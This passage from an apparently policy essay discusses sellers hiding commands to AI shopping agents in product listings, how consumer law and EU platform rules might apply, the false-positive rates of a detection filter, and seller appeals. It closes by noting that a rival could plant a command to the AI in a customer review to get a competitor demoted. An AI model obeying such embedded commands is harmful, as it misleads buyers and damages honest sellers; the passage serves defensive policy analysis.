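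Existing law arguably covers the command anyway. The seller wrote it to sell a product to consumers, and it changes the recommendation that a person reads before deciding what to buy. If the CMA's emphasis on effects is right, it shouldn't matter that the words reached the buyer through a model. The counterargument is that these laws concern how a practice affects consumers, and a model isn't a consumer. This objection is stronger when an agent buys without asking the buyer, because there may be no later human decision for the text to distort. One answer is that the buyer's decision to rely on the agent should count, but courts or legislators may have to settle the point.

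Platforms can ban such text in their own terms without waiting for that. Search engines provide a precedent. Jin and colleagues point out that search engine optimization practices encourage meaningful web addresses and image descriptions but prohibit keyword stuffing and link farming, in which sites link to one another to look more popular. Google's spam policies also prohibit hidden text meant to manipulate its rankings. A similar rule for shopping agents would let the Cedar's maker complain to the platform without having to prove that any buyer had lost money.

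### When a shop flags an honest seller

Any such rule will produce mistakes, and when few listings are manipulative, even an accurate filter can flag more honest listings than dishonest ones. Yu and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged 1.4% of the honest Amazon listings it checked. The same error rate puts small sellers at greater risk. A company with 1,000 products would have about 14 demoted and might hardly notice, while a company with one product would have a 1.4% chance of losing nearly all its visibility in the shop.

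Sellers who polish their copy seem only slightly more likely to be flagged. The filter flagged 1.7% of rewrites that changed the style in ways the researchers consider legitimate, such as using simpler language.

The filter is meant to let sellers learn why the shop demoted a listing, and appeal. It records which check raised the flag and the score for each of the five persuasion devices. This is useful, but a seller with a long description would also need to know which passage caused the problem. The scores may be less useful, because the two models that served as judges nearly always agreed about whether to flag a text but agreed much less on how manipulative each attack was, with a rank correlation of only 0.39. A seller who learns that its text scored 0.9 for authority can't tell much about how far to tone it down.

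Some of these protections already exist in EU law. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that demotes a seller's content for breaking the law or the platform's own terms must generally explain its decision and disclose any use of automation. Larger platforms must also let the seller complain for free, may not decide complaints by software alone, and must tell the seller about independent dispute bodies. These duties apply even if a shop keeps a product online but ranks it last, because a demotion counts as a restriction.

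An appeal is of limited use to a seller if the decision comes after the Christmas sales season. A shop could reduce the damage by restoring the last description it accepted instead of moving the product to the bottom. A wrongly flagged seller would then lose only its new wording while someone reviews the case. For new products, which have no earlier version, the shop could show the model a neutral paraphrase of the flagged text during the review. This would affect only the few listings that the filter flags.

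The reviewer also needs evidence that the filter didn't have, so the appeal should let a seller submit documents such as safety certificates. The reviewer should check who wrote the text, too. If the shop's filter reads the whole page and demotes the product for anything it finds, the Elm's seller could harm the Cedar by planting an obvious command to the AI in a customer review of the Cedar.
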